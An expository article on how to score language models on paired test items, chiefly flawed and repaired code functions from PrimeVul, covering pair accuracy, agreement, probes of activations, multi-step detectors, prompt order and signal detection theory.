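### Why the two answers go together

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for the net score includes zero, so their correct pairs don't clearly outnumber their reversed ones. These include models that flag almost everything and models that flag almost nothing. Another 30 models have net scores reliably above zero, from 3 to 22 points, and one has a net score reliably below zero.

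Even the models with net scores near zero give both functions the same answer more often than fixed-rate guessers would. We would expect this if the chance of a flag depends on the code that the two functions share. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of flagging any function with a lot of pointer arithmetic, repaired or not, and a 30% chance of flagging any other function. If half the pairs have a lot of pointer arithmetic, the model's overall flag rate is 60%. A fixed-rate guesser with that flag rate would flag both functions in 36% of pairs and clear both in 16%. This model flags both in 45% (the average of 81% and 9%) and clears both in 25% (the average of 1% and 49%). It gets 15% of pairs right and reverses 15%, compared with 24% each for the guesser.

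In general, the both-flagged and both-cleared rates each rise by the variance of the flag probability across pairs, and the both-correct and reversed rates each fall by the same amount. Such a model can therefore have much lower pair accuracy than coin flipping while its net score stays at zero.

Qwen3-8B also flags 60% of functions. It flags both functions in 44.3% of pairs and clears both in 23.7%, close to the rates in the example. But it gets both right in 20.7% of pairs and both wrong in 11.2%, while the imaginary model's remaining pairs split evenly between these outcomes. The repair affects Qwen3-8B's verdicts, but less than the rest of the code does.

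For the median model in the study, the both-flagged rate was 5.5 points above *p*² and the both-cleared rate was 5.5 points above (1 − *p*)². The two excesses are equal by arithmetic for any model, so they count as one finding. For 64 of the 68 models, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the answers to the two functions were independent. Of the other four, three flag practically every function and the fourth flags about nine in ten, so their answers vary too little to be more than weak evidence of independence.

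Each function had its own prompt, so a model couldn't copy its answer from one to the other. Cichoń and Dmitruk give the most likely explanation, which is that verdicts depend mainly on the text common to both versions. A repair often changes only a few lines, so a risky library call or a suspicious loop elsewhere in the function remains. Taking the majority of three answers makes matching verdicts somewhat more common. If a model has a 70% chance of flagging a function each time, the majority verdict will flag it 78% of the time.

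Using larger models or adding specialist training didn't reliably solve the problem. The best open models, two versions of Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, had net scores of about 21 and 22 points, about the same as Grok 4.3. Seven models with extra security training had net scores between −3 and 4 points.

### What a model's internal activations reveal

A model might give both functions the same verdict because its processing doesn't distinguish them, or because it does but the difference doesn't affect the verdict. Researchers can investigate this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's *activations*, which are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text.

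Cichoń and Dmitruk averaged the activations over each function and trained a probe to separate flawed functions from repaired ones. They tested it on software projects that were not in its training data. For each pair, they checked whether the probe scored the flawed function higher, which a random ranking would do half the time.

Cichoń and Dmitruk compared several methods on six models. The probe ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly, while the models' written verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, with identical verdicts counted as coin flips. They also asked each model a yes/no question and compared the probability of "yes" for the two functions, which ranked 45% to 55% of pairs correctly.

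Always calling the shorter function flawed works better than the probe, because the repaired function is longer in 87.5% of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at 564 pairs whose functions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. But on 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code, the median probe fell to 55%, close to chance.

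So the probe picks up more than length, but mostly it picks up code that repairs add, such as an extra check. The experiment doesn't settle whether this reflects a representation of the flaw or just the fact that repaired functions tend to contain more checks. It also doesn't show whether the model uses this information, because Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't alter the activations to see if the verdict changed.

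Ranking two functions is also easier than judging each one. If a probe scores the flawed function 0.8 and the repaired one 0.7, the ranking is right, but a threshold of 0.5 flags both. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) tested a probe that labels each function separately, using three newer open models. The models also received information about the surrounding program and warnings from an automatic code checker. The probe labeled both functions correctly in 20.2% to 22.3% of PrimeVul's test pairs and reversed the labels in only 2.3% to 3.0%.

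The probe's item accuracy was 58.9% to 60.0%, which was 7.4 to 8.7 points higher than when the same models gave a direct yes/no verdict on the same prompt. The activations therefore contain usable information that is missing from the verdict. But the probe still gave both functions the same label in at least three-quarters of the pairs. When its labels differed, both were correct about nine times in ten, much like Opus 4.8's written verdicts.

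### Systems with several steps

The best results on PrimeVul in 2026 come from systems with additional steps, such as retrieving information about known flaws or the surrounding program, or having several models check one another. Their scores measure the whole system, so they aren't directly comparable with those of a single model that sees only the function.

Fang and colleagues' system, AEGIS, works in four stages. The first lists suspicious lines, the second traces the relevant variables through the rest of the program, the third produces arguments for and against the code having an exploitable flaw, and the fourth checks those arguments and can overturn the verdict. Tang and colleagues' VulTriage makes a single final judgment after adding a description of how data moves through the function, entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and a summary of what the code does.

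*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonVul, a system built from three different models. One checks a function against secure coding rules, one compares it with a similar past flaw, and one looks for ways an attacker might exploit it. If their answers differ, the models debate for up to two rounds. If the answers still differ, the system labels the function not vulnerable.

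*MetaVul* keeps a single detector and improves its instructions. A second copy of the same model repeatedly rewrites them using the detector's results on a separate set of pairs. The finished instructions can then be used with a different model. For example, GPT-4o's instructions in the table below were developed with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| System | Model | Pair accuracy on PrimeVul | Repaired functions flagged | Net score (points) |
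|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaVul | GPT-4o | 23.7% | 33.1% | 9.7 |
| VulTriage, rerun by Lbath and Amini | GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 46.0% | 18.4 |
| AEGIS | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 36.8% | 13.6 |
| ReasonVul | Phi-4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 40.2% | 39.5 |

ReasonVul's result is the strongest in the table by either measure. Its recall and false-positive rate imply that it reversed only two of the 435 pairs. It still gave both functions the same answer in about 60% of pairs, and in two-thirds of those it flagged both. On JitVul, its pair accuracy was lower, at 28.7%.

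VulTriage's score depends heavily on the model it uses. Tang and colleagues reported 33.8% with GPT-4o. Lbath and Amini ran the released code with three open models and got scores between 14.0% and 26.0%. They state that they could not replicate the GPT-4o result.

MetaVul also did better with newer models than with GPT-4o. The rewritten instructions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's pair accuracy on 430 PrimeVul pairs by 25.8 points to roughly 39%, 2.9 times its starting value. Instructions developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised Opus 5's pair accuracy by 14.7 points to roughly 36%. These results are much higher than those of the single models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, even though the detector is still given one function at a time and nothing else from the program, so better instructions can reduce the problem considerably.

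The GPT-4o results in *MetaVul* also show F1 and pair accuracy moving in opposite directions. The new instructions raised the number of correct pairs from 74 to 103 out of 435, but F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.49, so anyone choosing instructions by F1 would have kept the old ones. With the new instructions, the detector flagged fewer functions, so its recall dropped from 58% to 43%, but its false-positive rate dropped further, from 54% to 33%.

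*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a system called Phoenix that scores still higher, at 64.4%. But Phoenix uses information that a detector wouldn't normally have. Before judging either function, it compares the two versions, labeled as flawed and repaired, and reads the public description of the flaw and the programmer's note about the repair. From these it writes a short specification that the repaired function should satisfy and the flawed one should violate. Another model then checks each function separately against the specification.

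In this experiment the specification comes from the answer, so the 64.4% measures how well a model can check code for a flaw that someone has already identified. Without the specification, the same system got 19.9% of pairs right, about the same as Qwen3-8B in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study. Wang and Huang argue that this isn't leakage, because the model that gives the verdict never sees the other function, and in practice the specification could come from a project's own tests or security policies. That would be a reasonable way to use the system.

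### Flagging both out of caution

One could argue that a security tool should flag both versions, because a missed flaw can let an attacker in, while a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. The repaired function may also contain another flaw that the repair didn't fix.

Wang and Huang found some evidence for the last point when they examined 97 repaired functions that Phoenix had flagged. They judged that 17 of the warnings identified genuine concerns. One function, from the QEMU emulator, contained a programmer's comment acknowledging the gap that Phoenix had detected. In another case, the repair had enlarged a buffer but introduced a new way to overflow it. Other functions can't be judged safe or unsafe without the surrounding code. Some pairs are therefore counted as failures when they shouldn't be.

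But this is unlikely to justify most of the warnings. GPT-5.2 flagged 83.8% of the repaired functions in the pooled set. Even if 17 in 97 of those warnings were justified, it would still have flagged more than two-thirds of the repaired functions without good reason. Caution also can't explain why some models make the opposite error. Qwen3-Coder, which Cichoń and Dmitruk also studied, judged both functions safe in 45% to 73% of pairs, depending on the test.

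False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rare. In the full PrimeVul collection, about 3% of functions are vulnerable. If a program had 1,000 functions, 30 of them vulnerable, and GPT-5.2 flagged code at the same rates as in the paired test, it would catch 28 of the flaws but also flag about 813 safe functions. Only 3.3% of its warnings would be correct, so a reviewer would do almost as well by picking functions at random. The real figure might be higher, because ordinary safe functions may look less suspicious than recently repaired ones.

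Ding and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for both kinds of error. It is the share of flaws a detector misses when it is allowed to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. The models they trained on PrimeVul missed 89% to 92%. A team that can tolerate more false alarms could set a higher limit and compare detectors in the same way.

The objection is based on a real weakness of pair accuracy, which can't exceed the share of repaired functions that a detector clears. A detector that catches 95% of flaws and flags 60% of repaired functions has a net score of 35 points, as does one that catches 65% and flags 30%. But the first detector's pair accuracy can't exceed 40%, while the second's could be as high as 65%. If missed flaws are very harmful, the first detector may still be the better choice.

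A cautious detector is most useful when something else checks its warnings, as in AEGIS. Its first stage treats all data from outside the function as potentially hostile and reports anything suspicious, and its later stages try to rule out the false alarms. Flagging both versions of a function in the first stage is acceptable if a later stage can tell them apart.

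## Agreement between answers and correctness of both

A model should give the same answer to both items in an equivalent pair, but doing so on a contrastive pair is always a mistake. Some researchers therefore score pairs by whether the two answers match, or by whether the model's answer changes when, and only when, the correct answer does. A model can do well on either score with wrong answers.

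Consider the item "A cake needs three eggs and Ben has four. Does he have enough?" and a second version in which Ben has two. The correct answers are yes and no, and a model can respond in four ways:

| Answer for four eggs | Answer for two eggs | Same answer? | Changed as it should? | Both correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
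| no | yes | no | yes | no |

The reversed answers in the last row change as they should, but they don't match and neither is correct.

Now suppose the second version only rewords the first: "Ben has four eggs and a cake needs three." The correct answer is yes both times. If the model says no twice, its answers match, as they should, but both are wrong.

*Agreement* is the share of equivalent pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. For yes/no questions, this equals the share in which the two answers match. In *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, Pan and Chen (2026) use *relation accuracy* to mean the share of pairs of either kind in which the answers match if they should match and differ if they should differ.

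### Testing without an answer key

A tester can calculate agreement and relation accuracy on yes/no questions without knowing the correct answers. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language models. In its invariance tests, the output should stay the same when the input changes, for example when a tweet about an airline names a different city. In its directional tests, the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

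*LGMT* (2026) applies the idea to logic. If a model accepts an argument that starts from "All birds can fly" but rejects it when the premise is reworded as "Anything that can't fly isn't a bird," the tester can tell that one of the verdicts is wrong without knowing which.

A mismatch on an equivalent pair proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a match doesn't prove that both are right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used datasets with known answers to measure how many errors are missed by tests that compare paired outputs. The evaluation covered about 561,000 tests on three older models, including GPT-4. In 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the outputs still had the required relation. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation was broken, so the tests missed almost three-quarters of the wrong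 original answers.

Some of those "wrong" answers were probably acceptable, because the datasets listed only one correct answer for questions that had several. But the result was similar for questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where the answer is one of three fixed labels. The tests missed about four-fifths of the wrong original answers on these questions.

The tests also raised false alarms. When the researchers checked 967 broken relations by hand, only 62% were real faults. Most often, false alarms occurred because the alteration had changed the text too much or too little.

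### Answer bias on the two kinds of pairs

A model that always says yes never gets both items of a contrastive pair right, but it gets both right in every equivalent pair whose correct answer is yes. If the correct answers are balanced between yes and no, these make up half of the equivalent pairs.

More generally, a fixed-rate guesser that says yes with probability *p* gets both items right with probability *p*² if the correct answer is yes, and (1 − *p*)² if it is no. With balanced answers, its expected pair accuracy is the average of the two:

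[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] / 2

This equals ½ − *p*(1 − *p*), where *p*(1 − *p*) is the same guesser's pair accuracy on contrastive pairs. The two pair accuracies therefore add up to 50%, so a stronger bias raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

| Probability of yes | Pair accuracy, contrastive pairs | Pair accuracy, equivalent pairs | Agreement, equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
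| 80% | 16% | 34% | 68% |
| 90% | 9% | 41% | 82% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Item accuracy is 50% in every row. If a test has equal numbers of contrastive and equivalent pairs, with balanced answers, every guesser in the table has an expected pair accuracy of 25% on the whole test. On equivalent pairs alone, the chance level depends on both the guesser's bias and the balance of correct answers. If 70% of the correct answers are yes, a guesser that always says yes gets 70% of the pairs right. The balance can't vary in yes/no contrastive pairs, because each pair has one correct yes and one correct no.

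Jiang and Zhai found a model with almost exactly this bias in their test of reasoning about people standing in a line. With 16 people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both wordings in 97.8% of pairs. But it was right only about half the time, because it said yes to nearly everything. Its pair accuracy follows from these two figures, because the equivalent pairs outside agreement are the ones with exactly one right answer:

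pair accuracy = item accuracy − (1 − agreement) / 2

For Qwen3.5-9B this gives about 49%, close to the 50% expected from always saying yes.

Pan and Chen's benchmark, SciValidityBench, includes pairs whose correct answers differ and pairs whose correct answers are the same. In each item, a model reads the history of a scientific project and chooses the next action from a permitted list. The two items in a pair differ in one fact about that history. In the "Blind Memory" module, the fact is whether the researchers saw the results before fixing their analysis plan, which determines whether the results can count as confirmation. In the "Sunk Cost" module, it is how much effort has already gone into the project. The future payoffs are the same, so the model should make the same choice in both items.

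When Mistral-7B received the relevant facts as a flat list, it chose correctly on about half of the original items in each module (51.2% and 52.5%). But it got both items right in only 1 of 80 Blind Memory pairs, compared with 42 of 80 Sunk Cost pairs. A tendency to repeat the same choice would explain both results.

All four models that Pan and Chen tested on these pairs had perfect relation accuracy on Sunk Cost in this format:

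| Model | Relation accuracy, Sunk Cost | Pair accuracy, Sunk Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 60.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 52.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 50.0% |

Phi-3.5-mini never changed its choice within a pair, and in half the pairs that choice was wrong. It was also right on exactly half of the original Sunk Cost items in each of the five formats Pan and Chen tried, as expected if it had a fixed preference. Pan and Chen warn that its perfect relation accuracy doesn't establish that it used the facts correctly.

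Relation accuracy can also overstate performance when the answer should change and there are more than two options. In a module about missing records, a gap might mean that nobody ran the experiment or that the instrument failed, and each explanation calls for a different next step. Mistral-7B had perfect relation accuracy on these 120 pairs but answered both items correctly in only 82.

### Changes that cancel out

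Jiang and Zhai gave each model 200 equivalent pairs at each of nine sizes and counted how often it got both items right, both wrong or exactly one right. With 4 people, GPT-4.1 got 98.3% of items right and got both items right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 people, it got 73.1% of items right. It got both items right in 56.8% of those pairs, exactly one right in 32.7% and both wrong in 10.5%.

GPT-4.1's pair accuracy fell by 40 points, while its item accuracy fell by 25. Pair accuracy fell further mostly because it requires both answers to be correct. If errors were independent, an item accuracy of 73.1% would give a pair accuracy of about 53%. The larger drop is therefore not evidence that errors in long lists are especially likely to affect only one of the two wordings.

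Average accuracy on each wording can hide most of the changes in correctness between the two. Over all nine sizes, GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original items and 72.0% of the reworded ones right, but in 592 of the 1,800 pairs it got exactly one item right. It was right only on the original in 278 of these and only on the reworded version in 314, so the changes nearly cancel in the averages. Its pair accuracy was 54.6%.

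Some of these changes would occur even if the wording stayed the same. Jiang and Zhai used the providers' default settings, which allow some randomness, and sent each original prompt a second time. GPT-5-mini changed its answer to the identical prompt in 24.9% of cases, compared with 32.9% when the wording changed. Most of its disagreement could therefore be variation from run to run. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3.6% and 12.1%, so wording probably matters more for that model. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure the effect of wording exactly, because a model's answers may vary more from run to run on one version of a prompt than on the other.

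Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed this variation in *Same Question, Different Answers* by using settings intended to make a model's output to a given prompt repeatable. They tested 13 models on several wordings of each question and compared the result for the original wording with the majority result over all wordings. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on a mathematics test by both measures, but 9.7% of the problems were right by one measure and wrong by the other. Since the two scores are equal, as many problems must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

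The most extreme case is Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. Its accuracy was 16.9% by both measures, but the result changed for 23.1% of the questions. Some of these changes may be between a wrong answer and no answer, because the grading had a separate category for questions the model did not attempt.

Training can also shrink the gap in average accuracy between the two wordings without making a model more consistent. In an earlier version of their test, Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on other kinds of ordering problems. The gap fell from 6.5 points to 0.6, but agreement also fell, from 64.6% to 57.2%. By the formula above, the model's pair accuracy dropped from about 42% to 36%.

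### More reasoning and longer lists

GPT-5.4 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. On lists of up to 1,024 people, its results without reasoning correspond to a pair accuracy of about 69%. Low reasoning effort raised this to about 95% and high effort to about 99%.

Jiang and Zhai then tried 200 pairs with 2,048 people. The pair accuracies below are calculated from their other figures.

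| Reasoning effort | Original items right | Reworded items right | Agreement | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 47.5% |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

Agreement is highest at low effort, where the model was wrong on both items in 32.5% of pairs, compared with 4% at high effort. Jiang and Zhai's correction for chance agreement implies that the low-effort model gave one of the two answers about 90% of the time. Guessing with that bias would produce 82% agreement, almost exactly the rate they measured.

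At high effort, the model was right only on the original in 31% of pairs and right only on the reworded version in 2%. GPT-5-mini's errors were less one-sided. The model didn't run out of space for reasoning, and on average it wrote slightly more for the reworded prompts than for the originals.

The length of the list may not be the only cause. In this experiment's shorter lists, the reworded comparisons all came from one end of the line, but at 2,048 people they were scattered at random. Scattering them in the shorter lists lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 without reasoning on reworded items from 82.6% to 74.9%, so their position matters. Rewording can't explain the errors on the original items, but the high-effort model still answered those items correctly 94% of the time.

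The failure also doesn't show that the model can't follow a long chain of comparisons. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. Someone who is in front of one neighbour and never appears again must be at the front. A model could therefore answer by finding a single comparison, and it could fail because it missed or misread that comparison.

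Agreement can rise while a model gets worse. Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in the smaller model Qwen3-8B. Agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but average item accuracy fell from 62% to 55.5%. The added agreement came from pairs with both answers wrong, whose share rose from 28.5% to 41%, while pair accuracy barely changed, from 52.5% to 52%.

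### Which score suits which claim

Agreement is a suitable measure for the claim that two people who ask the same question in different words will get the same answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They run an agent on the same task several times and score its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. They designed the measure to be independent of ability, which is reasonable as long as readers see the success rate beside it.

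Consistency often indicates correctness, but least reliably on hard tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took nearly the same steps on every run were right on 82% to 87% of tasks, compared with 41% to 65% when the steps varied most. But on hard tasks, automatic scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form, so the agent was consistently wrong in roughly 36 cases.

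Relation accuracy is suited to testing whether a particular detail affects a model's answers, or whether an irrelevant one doesn't. It needs no answer key, so a tester can use it on large amounts of unlabeled text. But on yes/no contrastive pairs, it gives full credit when both answers are wrong because they are reversed, and flipping a coin scores 50%.

Pair accuracy is the right score for the claim that a model will answer correctly whichever version it receives, and it requires an answer key. Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right on at least one wording, which they interpret as knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve. This interpretation works better for open questions than for yes/no questions, where random guessing would be right at least once in 75% of equivalent pairs.

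High pair accuracy on both contrastive and equivalent pairs is needed to show that a model responds to relevant details and ignores irrelevant ones. Mistral-7B scored 52.5% on Sunk Cost but 1.3% on Blind Memory, which suggests that the higher score came mostly from repeating its choices.

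## Showing both items in one prompt

Showing both items in one prompt gives the model help that it doesn't get when it reads each item alone, whether it labels both items or makes a forced choice between them.

One way that showing both items helps a model is by letting it compare them directly. Suppose a function copies a user's name into a 32-character buffer, and the repaired version first checks that the name will fit. A model that reads only the flawed version has to notice that a check is missing, while a model that reads both can find the added line and judge whether it matters.

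A model that sees both functions in one prompt also doesn't have to decide how suspicious code must look before it counts as "vulnerable", as it would if it saw only one. It can choose the function that looks more suspicious, and even a model that is far too strict or too lenient can get that right.

Showing a model two nearly identical functions in one prompt hints that their answers differ. A forced choice makes this explicit. Even if a prompt asks for two labels without saying that they differ, a model could still guess that they do.

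The hint that the two functions have opposite labels can raise pair accuracy even for a model that guesses at random. If the model guesses each label independently, its expected pair accuracy is 25%. If it always gives the two functions opposite labels, its expected pair accuracy rises to 50%, while its expected item accuracy stays at 50%.

The same thing could happen to a model with some knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7% of pairs right in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test and gave both functions the same label in 80.4%. If it had assigned opposite labels at random in those same-label pairs, its pair accuracy would have risen to 57.9%, while its item accuracy would have stayed at 57.9%. A rise in pair accuracy without a rise in item accuracy is therefore a sign that a model has used only the hint.

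### What comparison can gain in theory

Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much easier it is to compare two items than to judge each one separately. Psychologists use it to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, and the standard textbook is Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). The calculation below assumes an idealized judge, so its result is not a finding about language models.

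The judge reduces each function to one number, the *evidence* that it has a flaw. Flawed functions have more evidence on average than repaired ones. Individual functions vary around these averages, and this *noise* here follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The judge flags a function when its evidence exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*.

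Let the sensitivity be 1, and let zero be halfway between the averages, so that flawed functions average +0.5 and repaired ones −0.5. A judge with a criterion of zero is unbiased, because it makes both kinds of error equally often. It flags a flawed function unless noise lowers the evidence by more than 0.5, so it is right 69% of the time, as it is for repaired functions. If the noise is independent between the two functions, the judge gets both right in 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%, of pairs.

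In a forced choice, the judge picks the function with more evidence. The difference in evidence averages 1. Its noise has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent noises add up. The judge is right whenever the difference is positive, which has this probability:

Φ(1/√2) = 76%

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The judge's pair accuracy has risen from 48% to 76% without any change in its knowledge of code.

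Now suppose the judge favours flagging, with a criterion of −1. It catches 93% of flawed functions but clears only 31% of repaired ones, so its item accuracy is 62% and its pair accuracy is 29%. Its forced-choice score is still 76%, because a forced choice doesn't involve the criterion.

| Noise within a pair | Criterion | Item accuracy, separate | Pair accuracy, separate | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
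| Independent | 0 | 69% | 48% | 76% |
| Independent | −1 | 62% | 29% | 76% |
| Half shared | 0 | 69% | 42% | 84% |
| All shared | 0 | 69% | 38% | 100% |

The last two rows include noise that affects both functions, which lowers the pair score for separate judgments and makes forced choice easier. For example, a suspicious loop that appears in both versions raises the evidence of a flaw in both. If all the noise is shared, the flawed function always has exactly one unit more evidence than its partner, so a forced choice is always correct. Separate judgments are both correct only when the criterion lies between the two amounts of evidence, which happens in 38% of pairs.

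Paired functions have most of their text in common, so much of the noise is probably shared. Opus 4.8 flagged 71.0% of flawed functions and 55.2% of repaired ones, which implies a sensitivity of 0.42 under the signal detection model. The predicted forced-choice score is 62% if the noise is independent. However, reproducing Opus 4.8's four pair outcomes requires a correlation of about 0.9 between the noise in the two functions, which raises the prediction to about 80%.

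The 80% figure assumes that the model has graded evidence about each function and can use it when comparing, so it is not an estimate of what Opus 4.8 would do. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study of other models, a probe of internal activations ranked about 81% of pairs correctly, but ranking pairs by the models' own probabilities of answering "yes" was about as accurate as chance.

### Single functions and pairs in TREAT

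*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on a range of programming tasks, including finding security flaws. For this task, the researchers used two samples from PrimeVul. The first had 200 single functions, about half of them vulnerable, which a model labeled one at a time. The second had 200 pairs, and the model saw the vulnerable and repaired versions together and returned two labels. Gao and colleagues counted the four pair outcomes and averaged the results over three wordings of each prompt.

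The table shows six of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the pair outcomes.

| Model | Single functions right | Pairs right, shown together | Functions right, shown together | Pairs with two identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 90.8% | 91.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 80.3% | 88.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 73.3% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 25.6% | 62.1% | 72.9% |
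| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | 12.8% | 52.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.8% | 13.0% | 32.6% | 39.2% |

GPT-4.1 got 59.8% of single functions right but 90.8% of pairs. Thirteen of the 26 models scored higher on pairs than on single functions. The change in scoring can't explain these increases, because pair accuracy can never exceed item accuracy when both come from the same answers. The sample and the presentation also changed.

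Item accuracy equals the both-correct rate plus half the rate of identical labels, so the pair outcomes can be used to compare the two prompt formats on the same score. Of the 26 models, 20 had higher item accuracy when they were shown both versions together. The exceptions were four Llama and Gemma models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

That leaves the sample and the presentation. The sample is unlikely to explain such large gains, because the safe functions in the single set were mostly ordinary code, which should be easier to tell from vulnerable code than a repaired version of the vulnerable function. Other PrimeVul results suggest that presentation matters. GPT-4 got 12.94% of pairs right when Ding and colleagues showed it one function at a time, while GPT-4 Turbo got 49.5% in TREAT. But the model versions and prompts differed, so the comparison is rough.

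Gao and colleagues interpret their results differently. They call the paired task "more challenging" and describe pair scores as "generally low". They conclude that comparing two similar functions requires a deeper understanding of code than judging one, and that even the best models struggle with it. However, the pair scores range from 9.3% to 90.8%, and by a stricter measure, half the models did better on the paired task than when judging one function at a time.

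Comparing two versions of a function may require less understanding than judging each one separately. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the repaired function was longer 87.5% of the time. A model that sees both versions could follow the rule "the one with the extra check is the repaired one" and get most pairs right without knowing what the check prevents. If the pairs in TREAT are similar, a model using only this rule would score almost as well as GPT-4.1.

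GPT-3.5 Turbo may have had the opposite tendency. It got 13.0% of pairs right and reversed 47.9%. A model with no information should reverse about as many pairs as it gets right, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been responding to something that correlated with the wrong answer. It may have tended to flag the longer function or the function in a certain position. The description of the test omits which version came first in the prompt and whether the order varied.

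Some models apparently did not use the hint. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both functions in 72.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged neither in 81.3%. Asking for two labels is therefore different from a forced choice, which would not allow the same label for both functions.

Prompt wording also affected the scores. In vulnerability detection, GPT-4.1 did much better with one of the three wordings than with the other two, and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with one wording than with another. Averaging over wordings makes the scores less dependent on any one phrase, but differences this large are a reason not to attribute a gain to showing both items together unless the rest of the prompt stays the same.

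### The order of the two items

A model that always flags the first function in the prompt and clears the second will get every pair right if the flawed function always comes first, and about half of them right if the order is random. It will score zero if the tester shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only when the model is right both times.

Averaging the scores from the two orders is a weaker safeguard. It lowers this model's score to 50%, but a model that guesses at random with no position preference also scores 50%, so the average doesn't distinguish between them.

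Grammar tests have shown models both sentences in one prompt for some time, and their designers often vary the order. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave models a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, labelled A and B, and asked which was more acceptable. One English pair contrasts "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" with a version in which "only" comes before "Danielle". They ran each pair with the grammatical sentence first, then second, then in random order, and averaged the three runs.

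They chose this format partly because models had tended to say yes in preliminary tests with single sentences. A forced choice removes this bias, but they give no figures for those tests, so we can't tell how much the change improved the scores.

A model can still do badly in a forced choice. One set of Chinese pairs tests the rule that the word *haishi*, used in questions that offer alternatives, can't occur with the question particle *ma*. GPT-3.5 picked the right sentence in only 18.7% of trials. A fixed preference for option A or B would have given about 50%, so the model must have preferred the ungrammatical sentences. It got every pair right after reading Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation of the rule.

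Whether to compare sentences or judge them one at a time depends on what the test is for. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) used single sentences because most theories of grammar predict whether a sentence is acceptable, not just whether it is better than another. It also explains that comparison suits language models because the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences are directly comparable. The probability of a single sentence also depends on factors such as its length and how common its words are, so it needs some adjustment before it can measure acceptability.

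A tester can also compare the answers without showing the sentences together. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) gives each sentence its own prompt, asks whether it is a good sentence of English and measures the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compares these probabilities across the pair and counts the sentence with the higher probability of "Yes" as the model's choice. It also tests ordinary A/B prompts. With separate prompts, the tester supplies the common standard, but the model gets no hint because neither prompt shows how the sentences differ.

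### When comparison exaggerates a difference

The clearest comparison of separate and joint prompts comes from *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025). Nguyen and Rosseel wrote 70 pairs of tweets that differ in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". They asked 217 people and 12 language models to rate how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer was, and to guess the writer's age. The people saw the two tweets side by side. The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and both together in the other, with the order of the two tweets balanced.

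All 12 models' ratings matched human ratings more closely when the tweets appeared together in one prompt. GPT-5's average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.654 to 0.845. But a rule that rates every conventional spelling high and every unconventional one low reaches 0.717, because much of the variation in the human ratings is between the two kinds of spelling.

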